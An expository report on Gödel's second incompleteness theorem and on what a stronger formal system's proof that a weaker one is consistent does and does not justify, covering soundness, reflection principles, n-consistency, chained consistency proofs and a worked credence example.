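# Can a reasoner trust a stronger system because it proves a weaker one consistent?

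## What do consistency, soundness and trust mean for a formal system?

A consistency proof is a mathematical argument that a set of axioms and rules never leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians began to want such proofs in earnest after the paradoxes of early set theory showed that plausible axioms can contradict one another, and David Hilbert made them the goal of a research programme. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It can often prove a weaker system consistent, though, and some stronger system can prove its consistency. Logicians and philosophers study how far such a proof justifies beliefs about the system it concerns and the system that produces it, and lately so do people who design reasoning agents or software that checks proofs.

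Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. We can add an axiom stating that PA is consistent, which logicians write Con(PA). The enlarged system, PA + Con(PA), proves PA consistent in one line, by citing the new axiom. The proof is valid, but it seems worthless to anyone who had doubts about PA, because PA + Con(PA) contains every axiom of PA and any doubt about those axioms applies to it too. To decide whether the proof gives anyone a reason to believe anything, we have to distinguish several properties that the word "trustworthy" can refer to.

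### Proofs as numbers

A formal system, or theory, consists of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* requires that an algorithm be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A machine can therefore check any finished proof, and a program left running could list the theorems one by one. Running that program may not be enough to decide whether a given sentence is a theorem, because a sentence that has not appeared yet may appear later.

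PA has a few axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. These alone form a very weak system, called Robinson arithmetic or Q, which can do particular calculations but little else. PA adds induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether any given sentence is one of them.

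The sentences of PA are about numbers, whereas "PA is consistent" is about proofs. Gödel closed the gap by coding. Give each symbol a number, pack the numbers of the symbols in a formula into one number, then pack the numbers of the formulas in a proof into one number again. (A text file is likewise one long binary number to the computer that stores it.) Checking a proof thereby becomes a calculation, and PA can reproduce any calculation. So for each system W there is an arithmetical formula Prf_W(x, y) that holds exactly when x codes a proof in W of the formula with code y. Two further expressions come from it:

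- Prov_W(y), the provability predicate for W: some number x is such that Prf_W(x, y).
- Con(W), the consistency statement for W: no number codes a proof in W of 0 = 1.

The choice of 0 = 1 is a matter of convenience. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so a system of arithmetic is inconsistent exactly when it proves 0 = 1.

### Σ1 and Π1 sentences

A Σ1 sentence (read "sigma one") is a claim that some number has a property that a calculation can check, so one example is enough to prove it. For instance, 9 = 2 × 4 + 1 proves that some square number is one more than twice another square.

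No square of a positive whole number is twice another such square. A list of examples cannot prove this, however long it is, but the ancient proof that the square root of 2 is irrational covers all cases at once. The statement is a Π1 ("pi one") sentence, a claim that every number, or in this case every pair of numbers, has some checkable property. One counterexample would refute it.

Provability claims are Σ1, because exhibiting a proof is enough to verify one. Consistency claims are Π1. Con(W) is true if every number, when checked, fails to code a proof of 0 = 1 in W, so a single number that codes such a proof would refute it.

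Any system that contains Q proves every *true* Σ1 sentence, since it can do so by checking an example by calculation. It need not prove every true Π1 sentence, and the most famous unproved one is Con(W).

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

The theorem runs as follows. Let W be a consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic. Then W does not prove Con(W).

PA has more than enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem. The standard proofs need roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, a much weaker system whose induction axioms cover only formulas without "for all" or "there is". The theorem does need some condition of this sort, since the logician Dan Willard constructed consistent systems that can prove their own consistency because they are too weak to prove that any two numbers have a product. The system must also be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything,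 including its own consistency. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* concludes that a system's proof of its own consistency would be no evidence for it, even if Gödel's theorem allowed such a proof.

The proof uses a sentence G, constructed by Gödel, for which W proves the equivalence "G if and only if G has no proof in W". Suppose W proved G. Then W could check that proof and prove that G has one, so by the equivalence it would also prove not-G. Hence if W is consistent, G has no proof in W. W contains enough arithmetic to reproduce this argument, so it proves "if Con(W), then G has no proof in W", which by the equivalence amounts to "if Con(W), then G". A consistent W therefore cannot prove Con(W), because it would then also prove G.

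That last stage is where the hard work hides. To reproduce the argument inside W, the provability predicate has to satisfy three conditions, which Hilbert and Paul Bernays first set out and Martin Löb later streamlined:

1. If W proves φ, then W proves Prov_W(φ).
2. W proves that whenever "if φ then ψ" and φ both have proofs in W, so does ψ.
3. W proves that if φ has a proof in W, then Prov_W(φ) has one too.

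(Here and below, Prov_W(φ) is short for the predicate applied to the code number of φ.)

These conditions matter because other formulas pick out the same theorems but fail the conditions. J. Barkley Rosser devised one in 1936. It counts φ as provable only if some proof of φ has no proof of not-φ with a smaller code number. For a consistent system this gives exactly the ordinary theorems, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the system can prove its own "consistency" when the word is defined with Rosser's predicate. A cruder trick is to list the axioms of PA in some fixed order and consider "the longest opening stretch of this list that is consistent". PA proves that the system described this way is consistent, since consistency is part of the description. If PA is in fact consistent, the description covers all of PA, but PA cannot prove that it does. A consistency proof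 therefore always concerns a system *under a description*, and the reader has to check whether that description is straightforward. From here on, Con(W) is the standard sentence, built from a straightforward description of the axioms and a predicate that meets the three conditions.

### A consistent system with a false theorem

If PA is consistent, then PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent too. If adding ¬Con(PA) to PA led to a contradiction, PA would prove Con(PA), and by Gödel's theorem a consistent PA does not. But PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. If PA is consistent, no such number exists, so this theorem is false.

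PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. For each particular number, such as 17, it also proves by calculation that this number does not code one. No derivation turns these results into a contradiction, because refuting the existence claim would take all the infinitely many instances together, and a derivation is finite. Logicians call a system ω-inconsistent when it proves each instance of a general claim but also proves that the general claim is false. *On Gödel’s “Much Weaker” Assumption* (2022) notes that no system with only true theorems is ω-inconsistent. The axioms of PA also hold in "non-standard" structures, which contain extra elements greater than all the ordinary numbers, and in some of these structures an extra element satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1.

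In *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, a thread on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, Raatikainen gave PA + ¬Con(PA) as an example of a consistent extension of PA with a (presumably) false theorem. He also remarked that, by Gödel's second theorem, PA proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation. Koskensilta (2006) corrected the second half of this remark in the same thread. Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, but it does not rule out the system wrongly proving that it is inconsistent.

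PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, because it proves that PA is inconsistent and it contains PA. Another posting on the list, *T + ~Con(T) Refutes Its Goedel Sentence*, connects this to Gödel's original proof. A system of this form refutes its own sentence G, which is why Gödel assumed more than consistency when he first showed that G can be neither proved nor refuted.

Adding the axiom "this system is consistent" to a consistent system can make it inconsistent, even though the axiom is true. If PA is consistent, then so is PA + ¬Con(PA). But PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so adding the axiom that it is consistent produces a contradiction. Someone who believes only that PA is consistent therefore has no guarantee that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. They would have one if they also believed that all the theorems of PA are *true*, because Con(PA) would then be true as well,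 and true axioms never yield a contradiction.

### Soundness, reflection and trust

A system is sound when all its arithmetical theorems are true of the natural numbers, whereas its consistency depends only on what one can derive from its axioms. Many intermediate properties require truth only for theorems in a particular class of sentences. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, call a system sound for a class when all its theorems in that class are true.

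For a system containing Q, soundness for Π1 sentences is equivalent to consistency. If such a system proved a false Π1 sentence, some number would be a counterexample. The system would also prove, by calculation, that this number is a counterexample, so it would be inconsistent. Conversely, a system that proves no false Π1 sentence does not prove 0 = 1, so it is consistent. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) points out that even a very weak system of arithmetic can prove this equivalence for a suitably narrow version of the Π1 class.

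Soundness for Σ1 sentences is a stronger condition than consistency, and PA + ¬Con(PA) lacks it. "This program will eventually stop" is a Σ1 sentence, so a system that is unsound for Σ1 sentences can prove that a program stops when it actually runs forever. Łełyk and Walsh state that soundness for Σ1 sentences is equivalent to soundness for Π2 sentences, which have the form "for every number there is a number such that...", as in "this program stops on every input". The same pattern holds at higher levels, where each level adds another alternation of "for every" and "there is". Soundness at one level does not guarantee soundness at the next. For example, adding to PA the denial of its own soundness for Σ1 sentences gives a system that is sound for Σ1 sentences but still has a false theorem.

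How would one system *prove* another sound? The natural formulation is "for every sentence φ, if W proves φ, then φ is true". But Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth rules it out, since no arithmetical formula picks out the true sentences of arithmetic. There are two ways round the obstacle. One is to give up the single statement and use a separate one for each φ:

Prov_W(φ) → φ

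in words, "if W proves φ, then φ". *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023) calls the collection of all these, for φ in a given class, the local reflection principle for that class. The other way is to keep to a limited class, such as the Σ1 or the Π1 sentences. Truth within such a class *is* definable in arithmetic, so a single sentence can cover all of it at once. The literature calls this the uniform version. It is stronger than the local one because it also handles general claims, "for every x, if W proves φ(x), then φ(x)", where the local version has to take the numbers one at a time. In what follows, the reflection principle for a system and a class of sentences is the statement that whatever the system proves in that class is true.

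We can define trust exactly by saying that S trusts W for a class of sentences when S proves the reflection principle for W and that class. If S trusts W for Σ1 sentences and can prove that W proves some Σ1 sentence φ, then S can conclude φ without going through W's proof.

*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) observes that consistency is the simplest case of reflection. When φ is 0 = 1, the reflection principle becomes "if W proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and since 0 = 1 is refutable, W does not prove it. A system that trusts W for any class of sentences that includes 0 = 1 therefore proves Con(W). Conversely, the argument about counterexamples shows that a system that proves Con(W) trusts W for Π1 sentences, and in general for no more than that. Proving W consistent is thus equivalent to trusting it for Π1 sentences. Gödel's second theorem then implies that no consistent system with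 enough arithmetic trusts itself, even for Π1 sentences. Löb's theorem determines exactly which instances of "if this system proves φ, then φ" a system can prove about itself.

Trust in this sense is a rather weak notion, since it depends only on which theorems S has. An inconsistent S trusts every system for every class. Whether a person should share S's trust depends on what they have reason to believe about S.

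### Two senses of "stronger"

People may call a system S stronger than a system W because S proves everything W proves, and perhaps more, or because S proves Con(W). These two reasons are easy to confuse. In this report, S *extends* W in the first case and is *stronger* than W only in the second. PA + Con(PA) both extends PA and is stronger than it, which is why the opening example looks so tidy.

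A system often extends another without being stronger. PA + ¬Con(PA) extends PA and has theorems that PA lacks, but if it is consistent, it does not prove PA consistent, because it proves the opposite. The same can happen when the added axiom is not suspect. ZFC is the standard system of set theory, in which mathematicians can formalise most of mathematics. The continuum hypothesis is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that ZFC, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes. Adding the hypothesis to ZFC then gives new theorems but no proof of Con(ZFC). Gödel showed how to turn any contradiction in the enlarged system into a contradiction in ZFC, and the enlarged system can prove this. If it also proved ZFC consistent, it would prove itself consistent, which his second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system of this kind.

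Strength in the sense of proving consistency does put systems in an order. Suppose S proves W consistent, and W proves a third system, T, consistent. Then S can also prove T consistent, because if T were inconsistent, W could prove this by calculation, contradicting its own theorem. As Łełyk and Walsh recall, consistent systems with enough arithmetic therefore never form a circle in which each proves the next consistent, because any member could combine the proofs into a proof of its own consistency.

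Conversely, a system can be stronger than another without extending it. PA can reproduce the earlier, elementary argument that if PA is consistent, so is PA + ¬Con(PA). PA + Con(PA) has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it proves that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent and is therefore the stronger of the two. It does not extend PA + ¬Con(PA), and no consistent system extends both, since the two have contradictory axioms. PA + Con(PA) trusts PA + ¬Con(PA) for Π1 sentences. It cannot also do so for Σ1 sentences and stay consistent, because PA + ¬Con(PA) proves the Σ1 sentence "PA is inconsistent", which PA + Con(PA) refutes.

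## What does a reasoner gain by proving a weaker system consistent?

Suppose a reasoner accepts a system S, meaning that they are willing to believe whatever they can prove in it. If S proves Con(W), they can conclude that nobody will ever derive 0 = 1 in W. That conclusion is of little use by itself, but the consistency proof also gives them grounds for believing many of W's theorems, even if they reject some of its axioms.

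### How Π1 theorems transfer

Let P be a property that a calculation can check, and suppose W proves the Π1 sentence "every number has P". A reasoner working in S can then apply to W the earlier argument about counterexamples.

1. Suppose some number lacks P, and call one such number n.
2. W contains Q, so it can reproduce the calculation showing that n lacks P. Hence W proves "n lacks P".
3. W proves that every number has P, so it also proves "n has P".
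4. W therefore proves a contradiction. But S proves Con(W), so the supposition was wrong, and every number has P.

In step 2, the reasoner has no particular n to calculate with, so S must prove the general statement that *whenever* a number lacks P, W proves that it lacks P. The proof, which can be carried out in PA, shows how to turn any calculation showing that a number lacks P into a formal proof. S must also prove that W contains Q, but it doesn't have to prove anything else about W's axioms, which may concern infinite sets or even be false.

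Fermat's last theorem is a Π1 sentence. It states that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ when x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof uses machinery far removed from elementary arithmetic, but mathematicians generally think ZFC is enough to formalise it. If so, PA + Con(ZFC) proves the theorem. A counterexample would consist of four numbers, and anyone could check them by arithmetic inside ZFC. ZFC would then both prove and refute the theorem, so if the theorem is false, ZFC is inconsistent. PA + Con(ZFC) has no axioms about sets, and someone who doubts that infinite sets exist can still follow this argument.

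Koskensilta (2005), in *Hilbert and conservativeness*, states that if a system S proves Con(W), the consistency of another system W, and both meet some modest conditions, then S proves every Π1 theorem of W. Logicians then call W conservative over S for Π1 sentences, meaning that W proves no Π1 sentence that S does not.

Hilbert wanted consistency proofs partly for this purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program*, he separated "real" statements, which one can verify by calculation, from the "ideal" statements of the rest of mathematics. He wanted a consistency proof to show that every real statement with an ideal proof is true. By 1928 he also held that it would turn ideal proofs of general statements about numbers into elementary proofs. Koskensilta asks how Hilbert knew this. Hilbert may have had an argument like the one above, or he may have believed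 that elementary methods are already enough to prove every true statement of this kind.

By the same transfer, if W proves a Π1 sentence that S does not, then S does not prove Con(W). The logician Craig Smoryński used a closely related point against Hilbert's programme. Let S formalise real mathematics and W ideal mathematics, and count general statements about numbers as real. Gödel's sentence for S is then a real statement that W proves and S does not, so W is not conservative over S. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Detlefsen replied that Hilbert needed only that ideal mathematics never conflict with real mathematics, not that it be conservative. Ideal mathematics can meet this condition even if it proves real statements that S does not.

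A consistency proof in S settles both matters at once, but it gives the reasoner no theorem that was out of reach before, because if S proves Con(W), then S proves all of W's Π1 theorems. The reasoner does gain a new way to find theorems. They can look for a proof in W, where it may be shorter or easier to find, confirm by calculation that it is a proof in W, and then add the four steps above to turn it into a proof in S.

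### A consistent system that is wrong about a Σ1 sentence

A reasoner can prove a system consistent and still refute one of its theorems. If PA is consistent, then so is PA + ¬Con(PA), which is an equivalent way of stating Gödel's second theorem (Oxford University Press, 2016). PA + Con(PA) proves that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but it also refutes ¬Con(PA), which is a theorem of that system.

The four steps don't work for a Σ1 sentence such as "some number has P". If the sentence is false, W can prove of each particular number that it lacks P, but no finite collection of these results contradicts the sentence. By contrast, one counterexample, which fits into a single proof, is enough to refute a false Π1 sentence.

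If PA is consistent, every Π1 theorem of PA + ¬Con(PA) is true, even though the axiom ¬Con(PA) is false. PA already proves all of these theorems, so the false axiom adds no new ones. Suppose that PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a Π1 sentence φ. Then PA + ¬φ proves Con(PA). Since ¬φ is a Σ1 sentence, PA proves it if it is true, so adding it as an axiom cannot introduce a contradiction. PA + ¬φ can formalize this argument and, because it proves Con(PA), it also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves φ.

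Adding a consistency statement as a new axiom has a similar limit. W + Con(W) proves Π1 sentences that a consistent W does not prove, such as Con(W). But if W is sound for Σ1 sentences, the new axiom yields no new Σ1 theorems. Suppose W + Con(W) proves a Σ1 sentence σ. Then W proves "W is inconsistent or σ", which is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence and is therefore true. Since W is consistent, σ is true, and W proves every true Σ1 sentence. Conversely, if W is consistent but unsound for Σ1 sentences, adding Con(W) does yield new Σ1 theorems, by a theorem of Smoryński's that *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* generalises. PA + ¬Con(PA) is an extreme case, because adding its consistency statement makes it inconsistent, so it proves everything.

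### Certificates stronger than consistency

To accept W's conclusions about Σ1 sentences, the reasoner needs S to prove something stronger than Con(W). Logicians measure the extra strength with a scale of conditions. Łełyk and Walsh call a system n-consistent when it is consistent with every true Πn sentence. A calculation can settle any Π0 sentence, and W already proves the true ones, so 0-consistency is ordinary consistency.

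If W is 1-consistent, every Σ1 sentence it proves is true, because the negation of a false one would be a true Π1 sentence that contradicts W. The same holds for Π2 sentences, such as "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)" where R is checkable. If W proved a false sentence of this form, the sentence would fail for some number n. W would then also prove the false Σ1 sentence "there is a y such that R(n, y)", which a 1-consistent system cannot do. Łełyk and Walsh state the result for every level: n-consistency, soundness for Σn sentences and soundness for Πn+1 sentences are equivalent. A weak system of arithmetic proves these equivalences, so once S proves W n-consistent, it can also prove W sound for both classes.

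| What S proves about W | Highest classes for which S then trusts W | A claim the reasoner can now accept from W | A claim beyond the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| consistency | Π1 | "this program never stops" | "this program stops" |
| 1-consistency | Σ1 and Π2 | "this program stops on every input" | "this program runs forever on some input" |
| 2-consistency | Σ2 and Π3 | "this program runs forever on some input" | "this program stops on all but finitely many inputs" |

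ZFC proves PA n-consistent for every n. Unlike PA, it can define truth for arithmetic sentences, and can then prove that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of inference never lead from true sentences to a false one. Someone who accepts ZFC can therefore believe anything that PA proves.

The term "n-consistency" has another meaning, which *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji, 2015) compares with soundness. A system is n-consistent in this sense if it never proves a Σn sentence of the form "some number has P" while also proving of each particular number that it lacks P. This is ω-consistency restricted to Σn sentences. For systems that contain Q, the two meanings agree up to n = 2, but from n = 3 onwards a system can be n-consistent in this sense and still prove a false Σn sentence.

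Georg Kreisel showed in 1955 that even full ω-consistency does not guarantee soundness for Σ3 sentences. One proof uses Gödel's method of self-reference to construct a Σ3 sentence K that is equivalent to "PA + K is ω-inconsistent". If PA + K were ω-inconsistent, K would be true. Then, assuming that PA's axioms are true, PA + K would have only true theorems and so be ω-consistent, which is a contradiction. So PA + K is ω-consistent, but it proves K, which is false. A reasoner who has a proof that W is "3-consistent" therefore needs to check which definition the proof uses before relying on W's Σ3 theorems.

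### Replaying a proof and accepting an unseen one

If S extends W, a reasoner who has a proof of φ in W can turn it into a proof of φ in S without any certificate. They replace each axiom of W in the proof with a proof of that axiom in S and copy the remaining steps. This works for every class of sentences. A proof in PA is already a proof in PA + Con(PA), because every axiom of PA is also an axiom of PA + Con(PA).

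To accept in advance that φ is true if W proves it, the reasoner needs S to prove "if W proves φ, then φ". Being able to replay any given proof in W is not enough, because W has infinitely many proofs and S needs a single finite argument that covers every possible proof of φ. PA, for example, can replay its own proofs by copying them, but if PA is consistent, it does not prove "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because that statement is equivalent to Con(PA).

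A reasoner can also have the certificate without being able to replay the proofs. PA + Con(PA) cannot replay a proof that uses the axiom ¬Con(PA), since it refutes that axiom. But it proves that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, so it can still prove the conclusion of any such proof when that conclusion is a Π1 sentence.

PA proves that PA + Con(PA) proves Con(PA), since the proof is only one line long. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA) itself. Nor can it prove that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, since that would imply its own consistency. A commenter on the forum post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* uses this example to distinguish knowing what a system proves from trusting it to be right.

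An agent that builds a successor needs to accept the successor's conclusions in advance. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* uses a condition for such agents that requires only Π1 trust when the goal is a Π1 sentence and the possible actions have checkable descriptions.

### Delegating a question to W

*No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* describes an oracle, an ideal device that correctly reports whether PA proves a given sentence. Suppose a reasoner accepts S, which proves Con(W), and has such a device for W. They want to know whether some program ever stops. The device outputs only "yes" or "no", so there is no proof to replay.

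They might first ask whether W proves that the program runs forever. If the device outputs "yes", they can believe that the program runs forever, because this is a Π1 sentence and S proves W consistent. A "no" does not help them, because the program may stop, or it may run forever without W being able to prove it.

They can also ask whether W proves that the program stops. If the program stopped after, say, 5,000 steps, W could prove this by listing the steps, so a "no" means that the program runs forever. This inference does not depend on the consistency proof, because if W were inconsistent, the device would output "yes" to every question.

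Proving a system consistent is not enough to show that a program stops when the system proves it does. The post infers that the program really stops because PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers. A commenter on the post works out that, in general, this inference requires the system to be sound for Σ1 sentences. For a system that contains Q, ω-consistency is also enough. If such a system falsely proved that a program stops, it would also prove by calculation that the program has not stopped after 1 step, after 2 steps and so on, which would make it ω-inconsistent.

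A program can search through all the proofs of PA and stop if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If W is PA + ¬Con(PA), the device outputs "yes" when asked whether W proves that this program stops. A reasoner who accepts PA + Con(PA) can prove that W is consistent and that the program never stops. If they treated W's consistency as a reason to conclude from the device's "yes" that the program stops, they would contradict their axiom Con(PA).

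The difficulty remains even if W is PA and the reasoner accepts every axiom of W. Suppose they accept PA + Con(PA) and want to commit in advance to whatever PA proves about this program. They need to prove "if PA proves that the program stops, then it stops". They can already prove that it never stops, so they would have to prove that PA does not prove that it stops. That claim is equivalent to the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which PA + Con(PA) cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. In ZFC they could make the commitment, because ZFC proves that PA is 1-consistent.

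No real program could replace the device, because its answers would let us decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this. A real assistant working in W can search for proofs and report "yes" when it finds one, but while it is still searching, it has no grounds for reporting "no". A reasoner who receives only the "yes" must trust that the assistant searched correctly, and the consistency of W doesn't guarantee that. If they trust the search, Con(W) entitles them to believe a report that a program runs forever, but they need 1-consistency to believe a report that one stops. They could run the program to check that it stops, but if the report is false, the program will never stop.

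### Chains and circles of consistency proofs

The earlier result that consistency proofs can be chained is a case of the transfer of Π1 theorems, since Con(V) is a Π1 sentence for any system V. If W proves Con(V) and S proves Con(W), then S proves Con(V). For example, let W be PA + Con(PA) and let S be PA + Con(W). Although its extra axiom is about W, S also proves Con(PA), because Con(PA) is a Π1 theorem of W. When S proves Con(V), it also proves that V's Π1 theorems are true, so a reasoner can accept them after examining only the two consistency proofs.

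Someone who believes only that S is consistent can conclude that the systems further down are consistent too, because an inconsistency in V would make W inconsistent, which would make S inconsistent. Fallenstein uses this to show that every system in a long chain is consistent if the top one is.

Stronger certificates are also transitive if they all have the same strength. The statement that V is n-consistent is a Πn+1 sentence, and a system that proves W n-consistent also proves that W's theorems in exactly that class are true. So if S proves W n-consistent and W proves V n-consistent, S proves V n-consistent.

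If one link in a chain of proofs establishes only consistency, a soundness claim made lower down may not transfer to the top. For example, ZFC + Con(ZFC) proves that ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent, by the argument that applied to PA. ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves that all theorems of PA + ¬Con(ZFC) are true, since it proves the axioms of PA true and has ¬Con(ZFC) as an axiom. Yet PA + ¬Con(ZFC) proves the Σ1 sentence "ZFC is inconsistent", which ZFC + Con(ZFC) refutes. Only the consistency of PA + ¬Con(ZFC) and the truth of its Π1 theorems transfer to ZFC + Con(ZFC).

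Composition also rules out a circle of consistent systems in which each proves the next one consistent, because combining the proofs around the circle would give every system a proof of its own consistency. Łełyk and Walsh point out that this argument does not rule out an endless sequence of such systems, because the sequence never returns to its starting point.

It is easy to create a circle of consistency claims by accident, because adding such a claim to PA seems harmless to anyone who trusts PA. Self-reference allows us to define A as PA + Con(B) and B as PA + Con(A). A proves Con(B) and B proves Con(A), so each proves its own consistency, and both are therefore inconsistent. This makes the two added axioms false, even if every axiom of PA is true.

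## Does proving a weaker system consistent show that the prover can be trusted?

A proof in the stronger system S that the weaker system W is consistent does not show that S can be trusted, even if the proof has no mistakes and W really is consistent. Inconsistent systems can prove other systems consistent too, as A and B do for each other. The proof may seem to be evidence for S because a person who can check someone else's work usually knows the subject at least as well, but this reasoning does not carry over to formal systems.

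### Inconsistent systems always pass

An inconsistent S proves every sentence, so it proves Con(W) for every W, even when W is inconsistent. If we test S's reliability by checking whether it proves W consistent, every inconsistent S will therefore pass.

An inconsistent system S can prove a weaker system W consistent without a contradiction appearing anywhere in the proof. For example, ZFC proves PA consistent by constructing the natural numbers as sets and checking that they satisfy PA's axioms. If we add 0 = 1 to ZFC as an axiom, the new system is inconsistent, but it still contains this proof, because adding axioms never removes a proof. More generally, any proof of Con(W) uses only finitely many of S's axioms and stays the same whatever the other axioms are. A careful reader of the proof may come to believe the axioms it uses, but learns nothing about S's other axioms.

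If S fails the test by not proving Con(W), then S is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence. Passing the test is no evidence that S is consistent.

In 2011 Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, announced a proof that PA and even a small fragment of primitive recursive arithmetic are inconsistent. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, recounts that Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error and that Nelson withdrew the claim, while still calling the consistency of PA "an open problem". Logicians had known for decades that PA proves primitive recursive arithmetic consistent, but they could not have used that proof to answer Nelson instead of finding his error. If he had been right, PA would have been inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the consistency of primitive recursive arithmetic.

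### A consistent prover can have false theorems

Suppose we somehow know that S is consistent. Its proof of Con(W) still does not show that its other theorems are true. Let T be PA + Con(PA), and let S be T + ¬Con(T), or in full:

PA + Con(PA) + ¬Con(PA + Con(PA))

S proves PA consistent, since Con(PA) is one of its axioms. Assume the axioms of PA are true. Then PA is consistent, so Con(PA) is true too, and T has only true axioms. True axioms never yield a contradiction, so T is consistent. The last axiom of S, a Σ1 sentence stating that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, is therefore false.

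S is consistent even though it has a false axiom, for the same reason that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent. If adding ¬Con(T) to T led to a contradiction, T would prove Con(T), which Gödel's second theorem rules out when T is consistent.

S even proves its own inconsistency, because it contains T and proves T inconsistent. *The Unprovability of Consistency* includes an exercise to find a sentence φ such that PA + ¬Con(PA) refutes "if this system proves φ, then φ". The sentence 0 = 1 works for that system and also for S, because S proves both that S proves 0 = 1 and that 0 = 1 is false. So S correctly proves PA consistent but refutes an instance of its own reflection principle.

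A consistent system containing Q proves only true Π1 sentences. Con(W) is Π1, so a consistent S never proves Con(W) when W is inconsistent. But ¬Con(W) is Σ1, and a consistent S may prove it even when W is consistent, as S does here for T. Someone who knows only that a system is consistent can therefore accept all its consistency proofs, but should not accept its inconsistency proofs without further evidence.

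More consistency proofs would not show whether the prover is sound. For every sound T with enough arithmetic, T + ¬Con(T) is consistent but unsound, and it proves everything T proves, including every consistency statement T proves. Proving that the weaker system's theorems are true isn't enough either. ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves that all the theorems of PA are true, but if ZFC is consistent, then ¬Con(ZFC) is a false Σ1 theorem of that same system.

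The suspicious axiom is easy to see in these examples, but it could be much better hidden. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that every Σ1 sentence is equivalent to the claim that a particular polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers. An axiom saying that some long equation has a solution could therefore be equivalent to the false sentence ¬Con(T), and a reader would have no obvious reason to object to it.

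### When the prover extends the weaker system

If S extends W, any contradiction in W is also a contradiction in S, so if S is consistent, W is too, whether or not S proves Con(W). An outsider who has accepted neither system but knows that S extends W therefore learns nothing more from the consistency proof about how the consistency of one bears on the other. *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets as an exercise why a proof of Con(ZFC) in a stronger theory would hardly reassure a sceptic about ZFC. If the stronger theory contains ZFC, the sceptic has to accept all the doubtful axioms, and at least one more, before relying on the proof.

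S can prove W consistent because its additional axioms exclude some structures that satisfy W, but they may exclude every structure, which would make S inconsistent. To prove Con(PA), for example, a system must have axioms that exclude every non-standard structure in which an extra element satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1. A commenter on *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* describes more powerful systems as having more confidence rather than more knowledge. He points out that ZFC leaves fewer structures than PA, and perhaps none.

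### What happens to an outsider's credences

The following calculation, which uses invented numbers and comes from no published source, shows how far the outsider's opinions should move. Suppose the outsider has a credence (degree of belief) of 0.95 that W is consistent and 0.90 that S is consistent, and treats the two questions as independent. Multiplying gives the credence in each of the four possible cases.

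| Case | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Both consistent | 0.855 | 0.8953 |
| S consistent, W inconsistent | 0.045 | 0 |
| S inconsistent, W consistent | 0.095 | 0.0995 |
| Both inconsistent | 0.005 | 0.0052 |

The outsider now learns that S proves Con(W). This rules out the second case, because a consistent S never proves an inconsistent system consistent. The other three cases had a total credence of 0.955, so we divide each by 0.955 to make them add up to 1 again. The credence that W is consistent rises from 0.95 to about 0.995. The credence that S is consistent falls from 0.90 to about 0.895, because S was consistent in the case that was ruled out.

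Dividing by 0.955 assumes that S was equally likely to prove Con(W) in all three remaining cases. S certainly proves it in the two cases where S is inconsistent. But if both systems are consistent, S may be too weak to prove Con(W), and the outsider may not have known in advance whether it could. If the outsider had put the chance at one half, that case would count for 0.4275 instead of 0.855, the credence for W would rise to 0.99, and the credence for S would drop to 0.81. No choice of this chance makes S more credible, because a consistent S cannot be more likely to prove Con(W) than an inconsistent S, which is certain to prove it.

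The news can favour S if the outsider learns how people found the proof. For example, mathematicians may have worked in S for years beforehand, and would probably have noticed a contradiction if there were one. Those years without a contradiction would raise the outsider's credence in S, even if the mathematicians had been proving theorems about triangles instead.

How much the proof raises the outsider's credence in W also depends on their prior credence in S. If that was only 0.10, the proof raises their credence in W from 0.95 to about 0.955.

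When S extends W, the outsider cannot treat the two questions as independent, because S cannot be consistent if W is inconsistent. With the same starting credences, 0.95 for W's consistency and 0.90 for S's, the probability is 0.90 that both are consistent, 0.05 that only W is, and 0.05 that neither is. If S was sure to prove Con(W) in all three cases, the proof rules out none of them and the credences stay the same. An outsider who had started by treating the questions as independent would move to 0.995 for W and 0.895 for S on noticing that S extends W, and the consistency proof would not change those figures.

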